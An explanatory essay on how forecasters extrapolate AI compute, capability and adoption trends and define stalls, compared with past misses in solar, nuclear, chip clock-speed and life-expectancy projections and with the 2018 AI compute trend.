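# Stall scenarios in forecasts of AI compute, capability and adoption

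## Trend extrapolation and what counts as a stall

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending the pattern of its past values. A forecaster can use it without knowing why the quantity has grown, as long as the growth has been regular and its causes persist. Many expectations about artificial intelligence rest on extrapolations of the computing power that goes into a model, the difficulty of the tasks that models complete, or the money that customers spend on them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, calls the forward projection of its own capability trend a "naive forecast", which is a fair name because the projection includes no mechanism that could stop the trend.

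A stall occurs when growth in a stated quantity falls to about zero for a stated period, and the level reached is called a plateau. A stall scenario describes a future in which this happens and specifies the causes, timing and level.

### Doubling times and the S-curve

A quantity that gains the same amount every year grows linearly. One that gains the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and the handiest measure of its pace is the doubling time, the time it takes to double. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

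y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

A four-month doubling time means three doublings a year, so an eightfold rise. A seven-month doubling time means a rise of about 3.3 times.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. This is why forecasters like to plot such data on a log scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100). They can then extrapolate exponential growth by extending the line. Slower exponential growth gives a less steep line, while a stall gives a flat one.

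No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever, and the usual model of growth that ends is the logistic curve, or sigmoid. It starts out exponentially, bends, and flattens at a ceiling:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The early growth rate, r, equals 0.69/d, where d is the doubling time. The date t₀ marks the inflection point, where the curve reaches half the ceiling and absolute gains begin to shrink.

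By the formula, the percentage growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K). At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at nine-tenths of its original pace. At the inflection point it grows at half that pace, so a doubling time that started at four months is momentarily eight, even though monthly gains are at their peak. A curve at a hundredth of its ceiling grows at 99% of r and one at a thousandth grows at 99.9%, so early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

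### What AI forecasts extend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a slightly wider quantity, OpenAI's combined compute for training and experiments, from 2018 to 2025. By their estimate, it grew at a roughly constant rate, about tripling each year. The estimate is rough because they converted spending into operations, partly by guessing which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them.

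The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis, and finds the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

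A model's time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. It is also not a sharp cutoff between success and failure. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. The newest reading, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reported that progress was fast and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the earlier plot showed a doubling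 every four months and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability differently. It combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores before it rates a model. The difficulty is that models take different tests, and that a test stops being informative once every good model passes it. Epoch AI therefore assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

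score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is 50% when C equals D and 88% when α(C − D) is 2. With enough overlapping scores, a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best fit the whole table.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled by convention so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Its zero is arbitrary, so growth should be measured in points per year, not percentages. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. This is compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon, because the logarithm of the horizon also rises roughly linearly. Treating a point at 160 as the same amount of capability as a point at 130 is a modelling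 assumption, and probably not one to rely on heavily.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now hold the top two places, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Adoption is how many people or firms use AI and how much they use it, and revenue is what they pay for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at list prices, in October 2026, up 62% from September. This figure measures adoption within one company and isn't revenue, because OpenAI was using its own product.

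### Four things called a plateau

A claim that AI has "plateaued" may refer to a stall, in which the quantity itself has stopped growing, but often it refers to a slowdown, in which growth continues at a clearly lower rate. OpenAI's own compute projections, as Whitfill and colleagues plot them, show a slowdown, with growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower afterwards. The difference matters a lot in long forecasts. A quantity whose doubling time lengthens from seven months to fourteen will still reach any level the original trend would have reached, only later, but after a stall it may never do so.

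A temporary pause looks the same as a stall while it lasts. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, which scores 126.5. By September 2024 the top score had risen to 136.6. Any record of the best score so far has some flat stretches like this, because it rises only when someone releases a better model.

Tests also have a measurement ceiling, the point beyond which they cannot register improvement, whether or not it continues. A flat line near that ceiling reflects the test's limits and is not good evidence of a stall. Models that score 99% on a benchmark, for example, can gain only one more point. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the November update added much longer ones.

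### Growth in one quantity without the others

Compute can stall while capability grows, because developers learn to get more out of the same number of operations. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute by about 3.5 a year. If training runs stayed at their present size, that improvement could keep raising capability for some time, though how long is uncertain. In their model, researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better algorithms, so a freeze on all compute would gradually slow algorithmic progress too.

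Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in late 2024 and show how much a change of method can affect capability trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) associates them with a one-off jump in performance and a trend roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models, on three of the four measures it examined. Developers also increased the computing used to answer questions and the use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the same few months, so the causes are hard to separate. A chart of the size of training runs would probably have given little warning of any of these changes.

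Adoption can keep growing after capability stalls, because most potential users of a new tool take it up some time after it becomes useful. If developers stopped releasing better models tomorrow, firms could still find new uses for the existing ones. Better models may partly explain the 62% rise in usage at OpenAI, but so may researchers handing over more of their work.

Capability consists of several quantities, so a rising overall index could hide a stall in one field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI, but its 164 on the software version was below Fable 5.1's 167. Test scores differ even more from performance on paid work. Hong tried six models, including the top two on the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

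At OpenAI, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. By METR's method, that would put the 50% horizon for this work at roughly three hours or less, far below the horizons for METR's tidier tasks. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the tasks and scoring differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That would be a slowdown relative to the forecasts, but hardly a stall, since the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

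### Twenty-four months from a 12-hour horizon

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for it. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in 24 months and reaches 12 × 64 = 768 hours, compared with about 3.4 doublings and 129 hours at a seven-month pace. The table adds a path that stalls after one doubling, at four months, and another that stalls after a year at the four-month pace.

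| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Stall at twice the start | 4-month doubling, stall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| August 2026 | 34 h | 22 h | 24 h | 34 h |
| February 2027 | 96 h | 39 h | 24 h | 96 h |
| August 2027 | 272 h | 71 h | 24 h | 96 h |
| February 2028 | 768 h | 129 h | 24 h | 96 h |

In forty-hour weeks, about 770 hours is more than four months of work, about 130 hours is a little over three weeks, and 24 hours is three working days. The choice between the two doubling times changes the answer by a factor of six, and an early stall lowers the slower answer by a further factor of five. So a forecaster who argues at length about whether the doubling time is four months or seven, but ignores whether the trend continues, has dealt with about half of the uncertainty in this example. People tend to overlook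 the last column, which shows that a fast trend that stalls after a year ends up below a slow trend that never stalls.

In August 2026, the time horizons under the early stall and the seven-month trend differ by only two hours. Both exceed 16 hours, the point at which METR's older task suite became unreliable, so nobody using that suite could have told them apart.

### What a stall claim must state

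The forecast "AI progress will stall" cannot be proven false, because the forecaster can always choose another measure or ask for more time. A testable forecast specifies the quantity, the growth rate below which it counts as stalled, a start date and a duration. The quantity needs a precise definition because time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates are different series, as are results for the best public model and the best model inside a laboratory.

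The threshold and duration for a stall depend on each other because the measurements are noisy. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, about three points either side of its score. The ECI ordinarily grows 3.5 points in three months, so a flat quarter is almost no evidence of a stall. A flat year would leave the index 14 points below trend, which would be hard to attribute to noise.

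The record from 2023 shows how much a stall claim can depend on the duration chosen. The claim that the top ECI score would gain less than two points from 14 March 2023, the day of GPT-4's release, is true over twelve months. Over eighteen months, the gain exceeded that limit by more than eight points because of a model that OpenAI released two days before the period ended.

A usable claim of a stall might be that the highest ECI score of any public model will rise by less than three points between 1 January 2027 and 1 July 2028. At the present rate, it would rise by 21 points.

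## How official and scientific projections have missed, in both directions

Governments, international agencies and industry experts have sometimes predicted that growth would level off years before it did, and at other times projected growth past the point where it stopped. They published their projections with dates and numbers, so anyone can check them.

### Levelling-off expected too early

Solar power is the best-documented case. In the 2010 edition of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would install less than 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels a year, for a total of about 85 GW in 2017. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The actual total was 402 GW, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), and the world installed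 almost 99 GW in 2017 alone.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. Auke Hoekstra, a research engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted figures from 13 of 16 years of its outlooks against actual installations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains the pattern in Hoekstra's chart. The IEA's central scenario keeps annual installations at about their current level. A year later, actual installations have risen, and the IEA projects another flat line from the higher level. The 2018 edition even projected that annual installations would fall to 90 GW by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The world added 605 GW in 2025, according to IEA figures reported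 in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

In these projections, annual additions stalled while total capacity kept growing. If the world adds 100 GW every year to a base of 400 GW, capacity grows linearly, so its growth rate falls from 25% in the first year to about 7% in the eleventh.

Much of the error comes from the method. The IEA's central scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired. Koomey infers that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one, so without stronger policies annual installations stopped growing. He points out that this doesn't fit the history of panel costs, which have fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubled. If the world had installed 100 GW a year for twenty years from the end of 2017, capacity would have risen from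 about 400 GW to 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings. At 23% per doubling, the cost of a panel would have roughly halved, and people would probably have bought more panels each year as a result.

Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, reports that the IEA predicted solar growth of 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but actual growth averaged 38%. Because growth compounds, capacity increases 5.7-fold over ten years at 19% a year, but 25-fold at 38%. Creutzig argues that energy models represented climate policy crudely, often as a single carbon price. They missed the effect of support schemes such as Germany's feed-in tariff, and of buyers willing to pay extra for panels on their own roofs. Those early sales brought down costs, an effect many models also captured poorly.

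The IEA replies that its critics misread the outlook, because none of the scenarios is a forecast and each explores the consequences of different policy choices (*Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025*, 2025). That is a fair defence where governments later adopted stronger policies than the scenario included. It is a weaker defence where the scenario underestimated the effect of the policies it did include, because a scenario still forecasts how much the world will install if governments adopt those policies. The IEA's most ambitious scenarios have also turned out low. Its 2022 path to net zero emissions had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, according to Lopez, Keiner and Breyer in pv magazine. The research firm BloombergNEF counts 655 GW in 2025.

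Some critics DW interviewed suspected political motives, and DW notes that the 2010 outlook also overestimated nuclear capacity in 2017 by more than 110 GW. Politics may have played a part, but Creutzig shows that Greenpeace's scenarios from 2007 to 2010 also underestimated solar growth, and Greenpeace had no reason to understate it.

Annual solar installations may now actually be levelling off. They grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*, and the trade body SolarPower Europe expected them to fall by 8% in 2026, which would be the first fall in more than twenty years. BloombergNEF cut its forecast for 2026 from 753 GW in early 2025 to 649 GW that December and 584 GW in October 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast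 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports another cut at the end of November, mostly for China, where developers must now sell their power in competitive auctions instead of receiving fixed payments. A glut of solar power at midday has also spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe.

Published counts for 2025 range from 605 GW (IEA) to 664 GW (SolarPower Europe), a wider gap than the 8% fall that SolarPower Europe expected. A forecaster who took one year from one source and the next year from another could create a false stall or hide a real one.

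The IEA's 2025 outlook also includes a flat projection. In its Current Policies Scenario, solar additions average 540 GW a year to 2035, largely because grids struggle to absorb more, as pv magazine reports. This projection may be about right, and the reason given for it resembles what is happening in the market. But SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027 and reach 864 GW a year by 2030. GlobalData also expects a recovery from 2027, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). Even if the new projection holds, it won't vindicate the earlier flat ones, because a forecast of no growth repeated every year will be right in the year growth stops. By the time growth stopped, the world was installing about six times the 90 GW a year that the 2018 outlook projected for 2035.

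The United Nations has made a similar error about falling birth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, UN demographers have repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but rates have kept falling at about the same pace. The decline may recently have ended in South Korea, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the decline has to slow eventually. That limit doesn't help much in predicting when, because a rate of 1.5 children per woman could halve and still be well above zero.

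The evidence on birth rates is weaker than that on solar. It is a chart in an essay that argues against expecting trends to level off early, and it is better evidence of the direction of the UN's errors than of their size.

### Trends carried past their end

World nuclear capacity grew from 20 GW in 1970 to about 92 GW in 1975. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency expected about 3,600 GW by 2000, and 5,300 GW at most. At the end of 2006 the world had 370 GW, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007). The main estimate for 2000 was almost ten times the capacity reached six years later.

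Goodman and Krymm used different sources for each group of countries rather than simply extending the curve. For rich countries they used analyses by national experts, and for developing countries a market survey that included field missions to eleven of them. For centrally planned economies they used official targets where they could, and they extrapolated Soviet capacity from its past relationship to American capacity. Their figures imply that growth would slow considerably.

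| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1975, actual | 36% | 2.3 years |
| 1975–1980, projected | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 1980–1985, projected | 21% | 3.6 years |
| 1985–1990, projected | 15% | 4.9 years |
| 1990–2000, projected | 10% | 7.1 years |
| 1975–2006, actual | 4.6% | 15 years |

If nuclear capacity had kept growing at its 1970–1975 rate, the world would have had about 190,000 GW of it in 2000, some twenty times the total capacity Goodman and Krymm expected from all types of power station. They were right to allow for a large slowdown, but the actual slowdown was much larger.

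Their confidence came from fuel costs. After the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, they expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. They thought their estimates would hardly change even if fossil fuel prices fell by a third. They also listed financing, construction problems, regulation and public acceptance as constraints, and admitted that nobody could yet quantify several of them.

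Those constraints mattered, but the nuclear forecast also depended on an extrapolation of electricity demand, which failed too. Before the oil crisis, forecasters had expected electricity use in industrial countries to keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. IAEA (1989) explains that consumption in those countries grew more slowly than before, so utilities cancelled or delayed plants, while public concern grew. At 7.5% a year, consumption rises about sixfold in 25 years. At an illustrative 3%, it only doubles, and the world needs about a third as many power stations.

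The slowdown in nuclear power took a while to show in output, which grew by 24% a year in the 1970s and then doubled between 1980 and 1985, according to the IAEA. Utilities order reactors years before they open, so output kept rising from earlier orders after new ones had weakened. Forecasts changed sooner, as shown by the successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 that Goodman and Krymm list. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 GW and the one made in 1971 was 151 GW, but by 1974 the forecast had fallen to 102 GW.

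Forecasters of nuclear capacity sensibly responded to uncertainty by recommending ranges, but the ranges were far too narrow. In December 1974, even the US Atomic Energy Commission's lowest projection of world nuclear capacity in 2000 was 2,450 GW, more than six times the capacity the world had in 2006.

Chipmakers made a comparable error about clock speed, a processor's cycles per second. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a fifteen-year outlook by experts from Europe, Asia and the United States, projected that it would rise from 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) in 2001 to 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Commercial processors in 2016 ran at roughly 4 to 5 GHz.

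Growth also slowed in this projection, from 38% in the first year to only about 14% a year from 2013 to 2016. Kahng (2002), in slides on the roadmap's frequency model, also plotted a scenario in which speeds doubled every two years, rising from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to about 300 GHz in 2016. The roadmap's figure for 2016 was a tenth of that and still about six times too high.

The limit was heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

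C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance that the chip must charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, which made room for higher frequencies. When they could no longer lower it much, higher frequencies meant hotter chips. With C and V held constant, going from 1.7 to 11.5 GHz would multiply the power by almost seven.

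The roadmap's experts soon cut their numbers. The 2007 edition started from 4.7 GHz, down from the 6.7 GHz that the 2001 edition projected for the same year, and allowed at most a 25% increase with each generation of chips. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum comment that quotes several editions, reports that the expected long-run growth rate fell to about 8% a year and then to about 4%, although a change of metric makes the last figure hard to interpret. The comment also notes that the 2001 edition already gave reasons why speeds would not keep doubling with each generation, so at least some of the engineers involved knew about the problem when the industry published the 28.8 GHz figure.

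The ITRS described the roadmap's numbers as targets the industry would need to meet to stay on its historical trends, so, like the IEA's scenarios, they were not strictly forecasts. It marked in red the targets that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to assume that every target was on its way to being met. Such targets tend to extend the trend because they are meant to keep the industry on it, which makes them useful for planning research but quite misleading as forecasts.

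Official British mortality projections have missed in both directions. According to *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), by the Government Actuary's Department, forecasters from the 1980s to the 2000s typically underestimated how quickly death rates would fall, particularly among men. The decline slowed markedly around 2011, and official assumptions became too optimistic, even before the Covid-19 pandemic.

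The Office for National Statistics (ONS) projects death rates at each age and calculates life expectancy from them. It starts from recent rates of improvement and assumes they converge over 25 years on a long-term rate, which it chooses after studying past data and consulting a panel of experts (ONS, 2026). That long-term rate is now 1.1% a year, which would cut a death rate by 42% if sustained for fifty years. The low variant of 0.5% would cut it by 22%, and the high variant of 1.9% by 62%.

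The largest published revision is for children born in 2023. The ONS now expects girls to live to 90.0 on average and boys to 86.7, which is 5.5 and 5.6 years less than in its 2010 projections, according to Healthcare Management's *ONS lowers life expectancy projections*. Both sets of figures are projections, and nobody will know the outcome for most of a century. Some of the difference may come from a new statistical model. The long-term rate of improvement barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.1%, so most of the cut probably comes from lower starting points and slower improvement in the earlier years.

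Period life expectancy, which uses only the death rates of a given year, provides more direct evidence. In 2024 it was 79.38 years for men and 83.27 for women. The newest projections are lower than those that started from 2014, 2016 and 2018. ONS statisticians attribute this to the slower increases of recent years.

The Government Actuary's Department attributes the slowdown partly to heart disease and stroke. Deaths from both had been falling rapidly, but the decline stalled once doctors had made many of the easier gains in prevention and treatment. Dementia also became more prominent as the population aged, and pressure on health and social care after the financial crisis probably contributed. The slowdown and the pandemic shock that followed did not become a lasting stall. Life expectancy in England had returned to its 2019 level by 2024 and reached a record in 2025, according to The King's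 Fund's *What is happening to life expectancy in England?*

ONS (2025) projected that life expectancy for men would rise by about three years over the following 25 years, and the 2026 projections show a similar increase. The main change was a wider range, with the high variant raised from 1.5% to 1.9% a year. Forecasters who have been wrong in both directions are right to widen the range more than they move the central projection.

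### Passenger aircraft since 1960

Some stalled trends have no well-known forecast to compare them with. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, but since then they have cruised at around 500 knots (about 930 km/h). Someone who extended the trend in 1960 would have expected supersonic travel to become ordinary within a decade or two. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airlines bought very few.

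The speed of sound at cruising altitude is roughly 570 knots, and drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches it. Engineers knew this well before 1960, but they also knew how to build military aircraft that flew faster, so physics alone did not keep passenger speeds at 500 knots. Faster flight used more fuel per passenger and made a lot of noise, and most passengers preferred a cheap ticket to a shorter flight.

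The record for the fastest aircraft of any kind kept rising for longer. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of technology, with engineers improving propellers and then jet engines until each neared its limits and something better replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The overall trend lasted only as long as new technologies kept arriving, and a curve fitted to any one generation would have levelled off too early.

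### Limits, costs and assumptions

These errors are easiest to compare as ratios, except for those in life expectancy, which changes by a few years at a time.

| Projection | Projected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity in 2017 (IEA, 2010) | 85 GW | 402 GW | Too low by a factor of 4.7 |
| Nuclear capacity in 2000 (IAEA, 1975) | 3,600 GW | 370 GW in 2006 | Too high by a factor of 9.7 |
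| Clock speed in 2016 (ITRS, 2001) | 28.8 GHz | 4–5 GHz | Too high by a factor of about 6 |
| Lifespan of boys born in 2023 (ONS, 2010) | 92.3 years | 86.7 years, as now projected | Too high by 5.6 years, so far |

Engineers could clearly have foreseen a physical limit on clock speeds, since they knew the formula for power and could measure how much heat a chip could lose. For nuclear power, forecasters could set a generous ceiling from total electricity use, but the limits that mattered were finance, demand and public consent, which they knew were risks but could not quantify. It was clear that falling deaths from heart disease could not sustain the rise in life expectancy for ever, because there were fewer such deaths left to prevent each year, but it was much less clear when the gains would slow.

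Expecting solar to stall early was a mistake mainly because solar was far from its ceiling. Even in 2025 it met only about 9% of the world's electricity demand, according to RenewEconomy. If its ceiling is half of all electricity, which is Creutzig's more optimistic figure for 2050, solar would be at 18% of its ceiling, and on a logistic curve its capacity would still be growing at 82% of its original percentage rate. A forecaster in 2010 had no good reason to expect the whole market to saturate within a year. But the first serious limit seems to have been local, because one region can have too much solar power at noon even when solar supplies very little of the world's electricity.

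It also matters whether growth makes further growth easier or harder. Each doubling of solar production cut the cost of the next panel, which brought in more buyers. Each increase in clock speed, by contrast, made the next one harder to cool, and gains in life expectancy became harder once doctors had made the easier ones. DW quotes the economist Claudia Kemfert on the rising costs of nuclear power, although in 1975 it was reasonable to expect experience to make reactors cheaper. Of the differences between the groups, this one seems the most useful to a forecaster. But it doesn't explain why birth rates kept falling, since that decline has no obvious equivalent of a cheaper panel.

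Forecasts with a built-in slowdown have missed in both directions. The IEA's solar projections flattened almost at once and the UN's projected birth rates levelled off, in both cases too early. The nuclear and clock-speed projections also slowed substantially, but they were far too high. British statisticians assumed that death rates would converge on a long-term rate of improvement and still overestimated the gains. The direction of a forecast's error depends on whether the timing and size of its slowdown come from evidence or from a feeling that growth has gone on long enough.

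Extrapolating solar's past growth rate also missed. From 402 GW in 2017, growth at the earlier average of 38% a year would have brought the total to about 5,300 GW by 2025, while flat additions of 99 GW a year would have brought it to about 1,200 GW. The actual total was about 3,000 GW, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of 1.8 and the flat line was too low by a factor of 2.5. The extrapolation was closer, but by less than Hoekstra's chart might suggest.

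Forecasters can also check their methods against their own revisions, which should go up about as often as down if they use new information well. The IEA's flat line started higher year after year, a strong sign that its method was flawed. But a run of revisions in one direction is a poor guide to when the trend will turn. Forecasts of American nuclear capacity for 1980 rose at every revision that Goodman and Krymm list between 1962 and 1971, and anyone who then added a bit more to the latest forecast because of that pattern would have done so just before the forecasts began to fall.

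### Why famous misses give no base rate

Counting the cases in each group doesn't show how often trends stall, because people remember these projections for having missed badly. Suppose there are 200 growing technologies, of which 40 stall within ten years. Forecasters get most of them right, but badly miss ten of the stalls and ten of the technologies that kept growing. Someone who collects famous misses will find ten of each and may conclude that half of growing technologies stall, when only one in five did.

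The choice of examples also depends on the point a writer wants to make. Astral Codex Ten calls its three cases a "Hall Of Fame", with an AI forecast in first place, and in all three the forecasters predicted too early that a trend would level off. The cases illustrate the essay's point vividly, but an equally selective author could list forecasts about nuclear reactors and 28.8 GHz processors and argue that forecasters never predict the end of a trend.

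Accurate projections get much less attention than inaccurate ones. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer describe a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. The agency projected far too little solar and too much nuclear, so the solar chart doesn't show that it underestimates growth in general.

The date of the comparison also affects the result. Until 2025, solar was the standard example of a trend that did not stall. If annual additions stay near 550 GW for the next ten years, later authors may well cite it as a trend that stalled.

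These cases show that competent forecasters can repeat the same error for more than a decade, and that a projection allowing for slower growth can still be almost ten times too high. They are weaker evidence of how often such errors happen. To estimate how often trends stall, a forecaster needs a set of technologies chosen without regard to how their forecasts turned out. Systematic tests across many technologies are meant to provide such a set.

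## How earlier extrapolations of AI trends fared

Forecasts about AI have a much shorter record than forecasts about reactors or solar panels, but the oldest ones still cited, which are about training compute, can now be checked against eight years of outcomes.

### The compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis usually cited as *AI and Compute*, estimated how many operations developers had used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. Training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, took 300,000 times as many operations as training AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The doubling time was 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year, though OpenAI rounded it to tenfold. Before 2012, the doubling time was about two years. The individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold increase.

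Better chips explained only part of this trend. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the trend could last "several more years", because the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It also warned that cost and physics would eventually limit the trend, and that past data could not show when. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was less cautious when he told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technologies.

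Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford this. The calculation needs a present cost, a maximum budget and two growth rates:

years left = log₁₀(budget / present cost) / (g − p)

Here g is the number of tenfold increases in compute per year and p is the number of tenfold falls in its price per year. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. For a private company he assumed a budget of $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year, so costs could rise 2,000-fold, or 3.3 tenfold steps. With g at 1.03 and p between 0.08 and 0.25, costs reach that budget after 3.5 to 4.2 years. Carey's own range is 3.5 to 4.5 years, partly because he used 0.97, the number of years a tenfold increase takes, as the number of increases per year. A US government willing to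 spend 1% of GDP could sustain the trend for five or six years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more, giving Carey's upper limit of about ten years.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, shares its title with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated the cost of continuing OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, at Google's cloud rates. On that trend, training the largest model would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory by October 2022, and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If the price of compute halved every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, because each halving offsets only one 3.4-month doubling.

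CSET's *AI and Compute* reached a similar date by counting chips. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the 2018 trend continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would take every chip in every data centre for three years. Even if they had undercounted the chips tenfold, that point would come only a year later. They expected the trend to break within two or three years and thought it might have broken already, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with less compute than the trend implied.

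The 2018 trend had already stopped holding. The table extends that trend from the value Lohn and Musser give as of GPT-3's release date and compares the result with Epoch AI's estimates for three record-setting models.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | 2018 trend (FLOP) | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 80 times |
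| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | over 900 times |

At the prices Lohn and Musser used, a model on the trend line in July 2025 would have cost about $2.4 trillion. Brockman's five years of tenfold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 100,000. GPT-4, which OpenAI released near the end of that period, used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

### A slowdown that looked like a stall

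Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the ten largest models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. It recommended summarizing the recent trend as growth of 4–5 times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Carey was therefore right that the old rate could not last. Lohn and Musser were right about this too, and also that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly.

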